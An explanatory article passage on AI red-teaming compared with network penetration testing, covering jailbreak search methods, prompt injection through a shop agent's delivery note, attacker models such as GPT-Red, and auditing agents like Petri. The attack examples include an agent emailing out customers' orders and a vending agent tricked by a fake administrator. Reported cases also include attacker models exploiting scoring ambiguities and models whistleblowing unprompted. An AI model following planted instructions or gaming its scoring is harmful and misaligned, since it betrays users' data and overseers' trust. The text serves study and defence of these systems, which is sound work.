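# Red-teaming AI models, using AI to red-team networks, and independent evaluation

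## Two activities called red-teaming: testing a model and testing a network

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before anyone else does. In AI, the word covers two activities. Some red teams try to make an AI model write things or take actions that its developer has ruled out. Others try to break into computer networks, and have recently begun using AI agents for part of the work. The two groups use different tools and accept different kinds of proof, so a buyer who hears that a product "passed red-teaming" learns little without also knowing what the team attacked.

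*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. Red-teaming in computer security began under another name. From the 1970s, American government bodies and companies paid "tiger teams" to break into their own shared computers, and the teams nearly always got in. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began to assess classified systems with what it called red teams.

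Researchers began red-teaming language models in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. At the AI developer Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published a dataset of 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Of the four types of model they tested, only the type trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as size increased.

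The public first encountered the term "red-teaming" in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or to reveal a (fake) credit card number. CSET also reported security experts' complaint that typing clever prompts into a chatbot is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a system.

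### A shop, its agent and its order database

Suppose an online shop with some common security faults puts an AI agent on its customer-service page. The agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and sub-tasks. One tool looks up an order by number and returns the customer's name, address and purchases. Another sends emails. Both tools use a single database account that can read every order the shop has ever taken. Testers call the thing they are testing the target. Here the target could be the model alone, the agent, the web server or the whole company network.

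A model red team works through the chat window. It starts with a list of things the agent must not do, such as insulting customers or explaining how to make a poisonous gas from the cleaning products on sale. It then looks for jailbreaks, which are user inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The testers may write these by hand or use an attacker model, which is an AI model that writes or improves attacks on a target. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the target's behaviour or designs against its particular defence. For example, testers might switch to another language when a filter blocks the names of certain chemicals.

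A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether each attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the judge counts the attack as successful. If the team allows ten tries at each of 200 cases and the judge finds a forbidden reply in 14 cases, the ASR is 7%. The figure is meaningful only alongside the attempt budget, which is how many tries, or how much computing, the attacker gets for each case. The team should also report its coverage, the share of a stated list of harms, techniques or system parts that the test reached. If the team tried six of the eight items on the shop's list, it covered 75% of them, but the test gives no information about harms missing from the list.

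The model red team also asks the agent for a stranger's order. The agent declines, every time, and the team records a pass.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a network or program, and it ends with a list of demonstrated weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards institute NIST, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the shop and the tester agree on the scope, meaning which systems the owner authorises the tester to touch and which actions the tester may take. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* ranks scope among the most important and most overlooked parts of a test. During discovery, the tester notices that when the agent finds an order, the customer's browser fetches the details from a web address ending in the order number.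 In the attack, which takes a minute, the tester logs in as an ordinary customer and changes the number, and the server returns a stranger's name and address.

The server never checked whose order it was. The model red team missed this because they tested only the route through the model, where the agent politely refused. The penetration tester didn't learn about the poisonous gas, because no security feature failed there and nobody had asked about it.

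Both tests can miss a fault that involves both the model and the systems connected to it. A customer fills in the delivery note with instructions for the agent instead of the courier. Weeks later, the agent reads the note while handling a routine query and follows it, looking up other people's purchases and emailing them out. This is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The model red team had a copy of the chat with no live tools, so it had nowhere to plant a note and nothing to steal. The penetration tester did test the delivery-note field, but only to see whether the database would run text entered there as code.

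Adding the ownership check to the web address does not close this hole, because the agent's own account is allowed to read every row. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using rights that the outsider lacks. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, says that giving an AI system wider rights than the user it serves is a common design fault. She writes for a company that sells AI security products, but her claim is plausible because one account for everything is less work to set up than one per customer.

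Published research shows the same gap. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 69 papers on network red-teaming with 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the network papers recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers recorded exploitation of ordinary software or the early steps of a break-in, such as scanning for open services. This suggests that the two fields were learning little from each other, although a count of papers is weak evidence about what commercial testers do, since most of them do not publish.

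### What differs, point by point

Testing a network and testing a model differ in what the team attacks and whom a failure can harm. A penetration tester attacks code, settings, passwords and sometimes employees. As Sinha and colleagues note, the weaknesses there tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrongly set access rule, and source code is meant for people to read. A model's behaviour comes from training, and its developers often cannot tell why it fails. Network testers mostly worry about losses to the organisation that hired them, whereas a model can harm the customer using it or a third person, such as someone the customer poisons with its help.

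The biggest difference is in who decides that an attack succeeded. In a network test, the owner can check directly whether the tester read a file it had no right to read. The server keeps a log of requests, and the owner can plant a file containing a random string and ask the tester to repeat it. This judgment still depends on a policy. In the shop example, the server did permit the request, and the tester calls this a weakness only because the shop meant customers to see just their own orders. But that rule sorts every possible request into allowed and forbidden, and nobody needs to weigh tone or intent to apply it.

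"Harmful" offers no such test. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw in an AI system as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy, explicit or implicit, about safety, security or other undesirable effects. On that definition a reply cannot be a flaw until there is a policy for it to violate. The policy is also in ordinary language, so somebody has to read the reply and apply it. Go back to the 14 successes out of 200. Suppose that nine of those replies only name two cleaning products and warn the customer never to mix them. A strict judge counts them as chemical-weapon advice and a lenient one as safety advice. The first reports an ASR of 7% and the second 2.5%, from identical transcripts. (Judges also make plain mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

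Practitioners disagree about the aim of red-teaming. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, staff at contract testing firms described it as a simulated attack to find technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance.

Attacks on networks are also easier to repeat than attacks on models. The tester's altered web request will return the stranger's order every time until an engineer changes the code. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack may work once and then fail nine times. If it works on 2% of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1 - 0.98^k$, which is 18% for ten tries and 87% for a hundred. A team that tried this attack only ten times would most likely call it a failure, but if a thousand customers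 each tried it once, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

Developers also change their models and sell each one through several products. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know the version and access route before acting on a report, but most reporting forms identify the system only by the model's name. Network testing also produces unreliable results, mainly from automatic scanners, which NIST says raise many false alarms. This is a large part of why testers attempt break-ins, since a successful one proves that the weakness exists.

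Repair differs between the two cases. The shop's engineer adds one check to the server, and the tester confirms the same afternoon that the old request fails. The poisonous gas problem has no line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, or someone can put a filter in front of it, but either measure will probably lower the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. Either may also make the agent refuse a worried parent who asks which products to keep apart. Sinha and colleagues point to adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a classifier, on which researchers have made little progress in more than a decade.

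Some security flaws can't be fully patched, however. There is no general fix for Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, or for the weaknesses in the protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers patch the exploits they know about and make the rest harder to carry out. Patching and retraining therefore differ in degree, though the difference is large.

News of a fix also spreads poorly between developers. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models with the same one.

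Network testers rate severity on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The tester answers fixed questions, such as whether the attack works over the internet, whether it needs an account and how much confidential data it exposes, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. There is no comparably settled scale for harmful text. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the lists of harms varied widely and did not translate into one another. Academics they consulted added that a severity rating has to separate harm to an individual from harm to society. One rude reply from the agent matters little to anyone but its recipient. A slight, steady bias in how the agent treats refund requests from certain neighbourhoods would be a more serious finding, even though it might never upset a single customer enough to complain.

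Testing a network carries a greater risk of damage than testing a model. NIST warns that a penetration test may damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Testers can also leave behind tools that let others in. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a red team that got into an organisation through a web shell (a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a server) left over from an earlier security assessment.

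A model red team that works on a copy of the model cannot crash the shop, but the work can harm the testers. Sinha and colleagues compare testers who read violent or abusive output to content moderators, and recommend that employers limit the exposure and offer recovery services. Once the model has working tools, a test can also affect the shop and its customers. If a tester persuades the live agent to email 500 customers, the emails are really sent.

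### Cases that fall on the line

Network testing also requires judgement when the parties argue about severity. Everyone at the shop agrees that the server handed over a stranger's order. The penetration tester rates the loss of confidential data "high", which gives a score of 6.5 under version 3.1 of the CVSS formula. The shop's engineer replies that losing names and addresses is a "low" loss, which gives 4.3. The tester then points out that anybody can open an account in a minute, so the attack in effect needs no privileges. With the loss still rated "high", that raises the score to 7.5 and moves the flaw from the scale's "medium" band into "high". The tester and the engineer agree on the facts but, like the judge of a chatbot's replies, have to apply general words to a particular case. The formula then turns their choices into a score.

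Model tests can also have exact answers. In the DEF CON test with the fake credit card number, the model either printed the planted digits or did not. When testers can plant a secret, they do not need a policy on harm and barely need a judge.

The delivery note is the hardest case to classify. Like a jailbreak, the attack is written in prose and works only some of the time. But its result is a conventional security breach, which the shop can verify by looking at the outgoing email. The fix can come from either field. Training the model to ignore instructions in delivery notes would lower the odds of a breach. Giving the agent a database account that sees only the current customer's orders would remove most of what the attack can steal, even if the model still follows the note's instructions, and a competent engineer could do it this week. Sinha and colleagues cite the general principle that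 designers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put proper controls around them. This helps protect the shop's database, but it doesn't help with the poisonous gas, where the reply itself is the harm.

Someone who finds the delivery-note trick must decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found that Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, and sends content violations to other channels. OpenAI had separate forms for safety incidents and vulnerabilities, and the two could overlap.

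Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should become a branch of network red-teaming, because real attackers take the easiest path, whether or not it runs through a model. They also set out the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from software, needs its own reporting centres and bounty programmes, and would suffer if security people imposed the wrong structure on a young field. The case for joint testing looks strong for any agent that holds tools and data, because each team working alone would miss the delivery note attack. The case is weaker for harmful text. Network red-teaming grew up around losses to organisations, so network red-teamers have no particular skill in judging what a chatbot should tell a suicidal teenager, and Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists for that.

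Majumdar and colleagues think that both kinds of red-teaming have narrowed the original idea, which was to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. A red team in their sense would have attended the shop's first meeting and asked whether customer service needed an AI agent.

### Finding weaknesses, or testing whether anyone notices

People in network security use "red team" more narrowly than others do, and the distinction matters when reading their results. A penetration test looks for weaknesses. The staff usually know about it, and the more weaknesses it finds, the better the test. A network red-team exercise tests whether the defenders notice an intruder and how they respond. NIST's security glossary describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. In the shop's case, a penetration tester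 would stop after reading two or three strangers' orders, which is enough to prove the weakness exists. A red team would go on to read 40,000 of them overnight from one account and wait to see whether anybody calls.

The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), published by the European Central Bank (ECB), describes how to red-team banks and other financial firms. The ECB considers penetration tests useful for assessing technical weaknesses, often in a single isolated system, but says they leave out the full course of a targeted attack on a firm's people, processes and technology. So a threat intelligence provider first researches the firm and who might realistically attack it, and the red team then copies those attackers' methods on live systems. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, which is kept secret from the defenders, or blue team. The test has no pass or fail result,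 and because of its cost, it is usually repeated every three years.

In 2023, CISA ran an exercise of this kind against a large US federal agency. It lasted about eight months, and CISA's team spent the last three working openly with the agency's defenders. Before that, the team broke in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. It took over the agency's whole Windows network and crossed from there into a partner organisation. The defenders detected none of this, even when a bug in one of the team's programs sent out 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon. A list of the network's weaknesses would not have revealed that the defenders would miss an intrusion. CISA told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server promptly after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch. CISA also found that an unknown third party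 had exploited the same flaw. The exercise covered only one organisation, so it does not show how often government networks detect intrusions.

Models have no exact equivalent. The nearest would be to jailbreak a live service at length and see whether the developer's abuse team closes the account, and a test on a private copy of the model cannot measure that. Network testers who want to avoid the risks of live systems can use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks. It suits AI agents well, because an agent that strays outside its assigned target should reach only other parts of the simulation. However, a cyber range does not reproduce the shop's actual staff and their habits.

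### Who does the testing

First-party evaluation is testing by the developer. Second-party evaluation is testing by the developer's contractor, like the outsourcing firms in *Organization Matters*, which test models for the clients that built them. Third-party evaluation is testing by a body independent of the developer. These labels describe the tester's relationship to the developer, not the tester's skill. The developer's own team may know the model best and have the most time with it. A contractor brings an outside view, but the client pays and usually has a say in the scope and in what becomes public. An independent group can publish what it likes, but it may have to test through the same chat window as the public. It may also lack legal cover, since the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect good-faith research, according to Sinha and colleagues. By contrast, US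 law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal networks with or without the permission of the agency concerned.

Two other arrangements, audits and embedded assessments, go beyond attacking the product. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence that is not public. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with access to its systems, documents and staff. In the shop example, a tester using the chat window could try for weeks without learning that the agent's database account can read every order. An auditor could find this out in a minute by asking for the list of permissions, and an embedded assessor could ask the engineer who set up the account whether anyone had planned to change it.

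## How automated attacks on a model are generated

Nearly every program that attacks a model runs the same loop. It takes a goal, such as getting the shop's agent to email out other customers' orders. It generates an attack, in this case a delivery note, and runs the target on it. A judge scores what the target did. The program then keeps the attack, or revises it and goes round again until it succeeds or uses up its attempt budget. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, write the aim of the search as

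$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)]$$

where $x$ is the attack, $p$ is the target, $y$ is one of its possible replies and $R(y)$ is the judge's score for how harmful the reply is. The score is an average because the same attack can draw different replies, so a program that runs each attack only once will sometimes keep a lucky one and discard a better one.

Methods differ mainly in how they produce the next attack and what access they need. With black-box access, the tester sees only the target's replies. With white-box access, the tester also has the target's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually have only black-box access, while its developer has both.

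### Scanners with fixed prompts

The simplest way to generate attacks is to reuse prompts that have worked before. A scanner stores these prompts and changes them mechanically, for example by encoding the request, translating it or wrapping it in a role-play template. The open-source scanner garak, which Derczynski and colleagues published in 2024, consists of probes and detectors. A probe sends prompts meant to bring out one kind of failure, such as recommending a software package that does not exist (a criminal could register the name and fill the package with malware). A detector then checks the reply for that failure.

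Many detectors are simple pattern-matching programs. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that such a detector is accurate about what it looks for but misses a model that does the forbidden thing in an unexpected form. It may also report a successful attack when the model has refused in unexpected words.

A scanner needs only black-box access and skips the revision step, so it takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat. It is useful for checking whether a model update has reintroduced a vulnerability that had been fixed. Its results are poor evidence about new attacks, because anyone can train a model on published prompts and, as Diao and colleagues note, static collections may end up in training data anyway.

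### Gradient-guided search

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of text to add after a forbidden request. The program first chooses an agreeable opening line for the reply, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually carry on. It then looks for the suffix $s$ that makes this opening most likely, by minimising

$$L(s) = -\log p(\text{opening} \mid \text{request} + s)$$

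A suffix consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. At each step, the program uses the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would lower $L$. The estimate is rough, because a token cannot change by a small amount the way a number can. So the program picks several hundred promising single-token swaps, runs the model on each and keeps the one that gives the lowest $L$. After hundreds of steps, the suffix is often gibberish.

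GCG needs white-box access, but attackers can run it on a model whose weights are public and then try the resulting suffix on a closed one. A filter that flags improbable text can catch these gibberish suffixes, and later methods such as AutoDAN aimed for more natural wording. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that such search methods often need a great many queries and transfer poorly to new models or settings. They see these methods as complementary to attacks written by a language model, which are now used in most of the work on closed models and agents.

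### Attacker models that revise their attempts

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues also published in 2023, needs only black-box access. An attacker model receives the goal and writes an attack. The target replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The program returns the attack, reply and score to the attacker model, which writes a possible explanation of what went wrong and tries again. PAIR's attacks are ordinary prose. The paper's title gives a limit of about twenty queries.

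An attacker model that keeps revising a single attack can get stuck, for instance by refining a cover story that will never work on the target. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, searches a tree of attacks instead. The program might keep the ten best attacks so far and ask for four variants of each. A checking model discards any of the 40 drafts that no longer serve the goal, which saves queries to the target. The target answers the rest, a judge scores the answers, and the ten highest-scoring attacks are used to generate the next round.

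An attacker model succeeds more often when it sees the result of each attempt before writing the next. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared this with independent attempts, giving the same attacker model the same number of queries to a target each way. The advantage of feedback grew with the number of queries.

The specific programs PAIR and TAP are now outdated, but their loop is still used with stronger models and better tools. A current attacker model can use a terminal, keep its drafts in files and write a short program that tries dozens of variants on the target at once.

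### Keeping the best attack in each cell of a grid

A search that rewards only success tends to find one trick and repeat it. Quality-diversity search prevents this by dividing the space of attacks into cells and keeping the best attack found for each. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, comes from 2015 work on evolutionary computing, and *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied it to language models.

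For the shop, the rows of the grid might be the eight harms on the model red team's list and the columns five styles of attack, such as role-play or false authority, which makes 40 cells. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell, say "poisonous gas, false authority", and has a model rewrite the prompt to fit the cell. It then runs the target on the new prompt. If the cell is empty, the program stores the new prompt there. If not, a judge compares the target's replies to the new and old prompts, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. A mediocre attack can stay in a cell until a better one is found, and the program can later rewrite it into a good attack for another cell. The program needs only black-box access to the target. However, it searches only for the harms that people have listed in the grid.

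Diao and colleagues object that methods like these start from a set of seed prompts and produce prompts that stay close to it. Their program, AutoRed, uses no seeds. It gives an attacker model a description of an imaginary person and asks for a harmful request from that person's point of view. A second model, trained on the results of attacks on six small target models, predicts how many of the six each request would succeed against, and the program sends low-scoring requests back for rewriting. The 820 requests with the top score succeeded on 82% of tries against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompts from GPTFuzzer, a 2023 program that mutates jailbreak templates, succeeded on 5.5% and 0.6%.

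The comparison favors AutoRed because its requests, unlike those in the rival sets, had already passed a filter for success. GPTFuzzer's low scores still suggest how quickly a published technique can lose its effectiveness.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

None of these methods changes the attacker model, so it doesn't improve from one search to the next. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, making it more likely to generate the kinds of attack that worked before. The 2022 experiments in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* included a version of this. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first used a program to generate a varied list of goals, then trained the attacker to reach them.

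By the end of 2025, OpenAI had trained such an attacker against the agent in its web browser, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who do not see the agent's reasoning. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because such attacks unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, and only the final outcome shows whether they worked.

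Training needs a reward, $r$, for each attack. In the simplest scheme, $r$ is 1 if the judge counts the attack as successful and 0 if not. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a common method called group-relative policy optimisation. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

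$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. (The program adds a tiny number to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The result, $A_i$, is the attack's advantage. Training raises the probability of the words in attacks with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

Say the attacker writes four delivery notes and only the last one works. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful note gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. When all four fail, one note may have come much closer than the others, but the rewards do not record that.

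This matters most at the start, when successes are rare. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker on groups of 16 attacks. Over the first few updates, about 4% of attacks succeeded, and only 39% of groups contained both successes and failures. By the end, about 40% of attacks succeeded and 89% of groups were mixed, though the attacks had also become more repetitive.

One remedy is partial credit. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues score how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so two failures can get different rewards. But partial credit can also reward the wrong skill. Padmakumar and colleagues give 1 for a success, 0 for a well-formed attack that fails and −0.2 for output from which the program cannot extract an attack. If three of four attempts are well-formed failures and the fourth contains no extractable attack, the advantages are 0.58 for each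 of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. These are as large as in the delivery-note example, but the attacker has learned only to format its output.

### Training on some goals and testing on others

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester describes in plain language, including goals it hadn't been trained on. They took the goals from garak but left out its prompts. For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging the reply. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write attacks from these materials, using a judge model to set the reward by applying the rubric.

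Training raised the success rate of the best version of the attacker from 33.9% to 85% on goals of the kind it had trained on, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals, although it had done slightly worse in the tests the researchers used to choose the best version.

The drop is hard to interpret because different judges produced the two sets of figures. A language model with rubrics judged the familiar goals, much as in training, while garak's detectors judged the new ones. The 85% may be partly due to the attacker having learned what rubrics reward, and the 29.4% may be too low because the detectors missed real successes. On a few new goals every version scored zero because the large model had changed the goal while elaborating it, so the detector was no longer checking for what the attacker was trying to do.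 Still, success on some new goals peaked early in training and then fell, as you would expect if the attacker was memorising its goals. The safest reading is that the attacker generalises somewhat, but a tester with an unusual goal should not count on a success rate near 85%.

### GPT-Red

The largest published attempt to train an attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The main purpose was to find prompt injections and train the next model, GPT-5.6, on them so that it would resist such attacks.

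GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as answering a question from a customer's emails, and a place where an outsider could have written something. The program gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting a secret key sent to an outside address, and shows it the user's latest message and the text it may replace. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender as often as its budget allows and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs, inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes the user's task, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

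The rules on valid attacks keep GPT-Red from winning by means that no real attacker would have. It can change only one tool's response or a few unprivileged files. For example, it may rewrite one search result, but not the search tool or the user's own instruction file. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits and sometimes against others, such as a maximum length. An invalid attack scores zero. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it, since the attacker would gain nothing new.

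These checks do not catch everything. In one exercise, the defender was told never to output emojis or symbols. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. Such successes reveal faults in the scoring rather than security breaches.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many models at once, some of them strong against different types of attack. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that had beaten one model often failed when replayed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

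OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on scenarios from a public contest in which people had planted instructions for AI agents. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Training explains only part of the gap. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better once it could practise on the defender. They add in a footnote that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

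GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as an administrator and got the live agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is more convincing than a simulated test because the system and its stock were real. But it was only one system, and an outsider would have had to build the simulation first.

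The other half of the claim is that training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 harder to attack. The results depend heavily on the test.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in a chat message | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red's planted instructions in the contest scenarios | over 96% |
| Attacks that human contestants had written in 2025 | 100%, after correcting one scoring error |
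| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Strongest attacks, and types of task, that OpenAI kept out of training | from just over 50% to 89% |

The table's last row deserves more attention than the first because it comes closest to the attacks a new attacker would use, although OpenAI notes that ambiguous tasks and scoring errors make a perfect score impossible in some tests. The human attacks are a weaker check than the 100% result suggests, because the contestants wrote them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed. At that rate, ten independent tries have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success. A finished product should do better, because the contest test left out OpenAI's safeguards outside the model.

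OpenAI produced all these figures itself. It trained the attacker and the defender, then ran and scored the tests. The contest scenarios came from outside, but OpenAI ran its own copy of them. It keeps GPT-Red internal, which is sensible because the system is built to break into AI agents, but this means nobody outside the company can repeat the central experiments.

OpenAI expects each more robust model to train a stronger attacker, which will then train a still more robust model. The way advantages are calculated may make this difficult. If an attacker succeeds on 0.05% of tries, fewer than one group of 16 in a hundred will contain a success, and the attacker will learn nothing from the rest. Partial credit, easier defenders and more practice per attack would all help, so the problem doesn't rule out the cycle OpenAI expects. The company says that GPT-Red has so far had less training on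 jailbreaks, long conversations and images.

### Auditing agents

Unlike a jailbreak search, which starts from a specific failure, an auditing agent can start from a situation and look for anything that goes wrong in it. The best-known auditing agent is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025.

A researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. For the shop, an auditor model might be asked to play a manager who wants a summary of this week's complaints, and to hide among them evidence that the shop is knowingly selling a dangerous heater. The auditor then writes the target's instructions, makes up tools, sends messages as the manager and writes the result whenever the target calls a tool. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, and the target has no memory of the abandoned branch. Finally,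 a judge model scores the transcript on 36 standard dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid shutdown. It scores all of them whatever the seed was about, so an audit can reveal behaviour the researcher wasn't looking for. The auditor needs only black-box access, though some of its techniques depend on what the target's provider allows.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models from three developers took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 2,775 scored results for each target on every dimension. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest. Using several judges was sensible, since Anthropic found slight signs that some favoured models from their own family. Anthropic also warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms. Only a minority of seeds are designed to elicit any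 given behaviour, so a deception score of 0.1 does not mean that a model deceives one user in ten.

In one of the trial's surprising results, several models playing an employee with access to a company's files reported "wrongdoing" to outsiders even when it was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models were responding partly to how the story was set up.

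An auditor can also produce the behaviour it is meant to observe. Early versions of Petri asked leading questions or pressed the target repeatedly until it gave in. In the whistleblowing tests, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so the test measured whether the target follows hints rather than what it decides on its own. The opposite error occurs when a target recognises that a scenario is artificial and behaves better than it would in real use. Anthropic thought this had slightly lowered some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for bad behaviour.

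Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri 2.0 (2026) came with 181 seeds and better measures against targets that recognise a test. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with the red team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Bloom (2025) is narrower. It takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and estimates how often and how strongly it appears. A researcher might use Petri to discover that the shop's agent flatters customers, and Bloom to find out how much.

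Other groups have tried to make audits more realistic. In Petri's standard setup the auditor invents every tool result, whereas *ANCHOR* (2026) audits real command-line agents, such as Claude Code, acting on a live system. Its targets never refused, while the same models refused between 20% and 79% of the time under Petri. Even when the researchers gave Petri their own tasks and a stronger auditor model, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 83% of the time. They attribute the difference to their specially trained auditor and the software around it. However, their comparison measures how much harmful behaviour an auditor can elicit, which a tool for observing what models do unprompted should not necessarily try to maximise.

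Giving the auditor more information does not reliably help either. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether Petri's auditor would do better with a real codebase or with transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. The codebase sometimes reduced the amount of unwanted behaviour the auditor brought out, and the transcripts made no convincing difference. Anyone comparing two audits of the same model therefore needs to know what information each auditor was given.

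## Controlled experiments: what an attack success rate shows

Most laboratory tests of attacks on a model end in one number, the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a tester has $n$ goals and makes up to $K$ attempts at each. Let $J(y_{ik})$ be 1 if the judge counts the target's reply to attempt $k$ at goal $i$ as a success, and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \le K} J(y_{ik})$$

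The maximum is 1 if any attempt at a goal works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues therefore point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals reached, not successful attacks. The shop's ASR of 7%, for example, came from 2,000 attacks. If exactly one attack succeeded in each of the 14 successful cases, only 0.7% of the attacks worked.

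An attack success rate depends on the goals, the attempt budget, the judge and the attacker. A tester can change the rate substantially by varying any of these, even if the model stays the same.

### The goals

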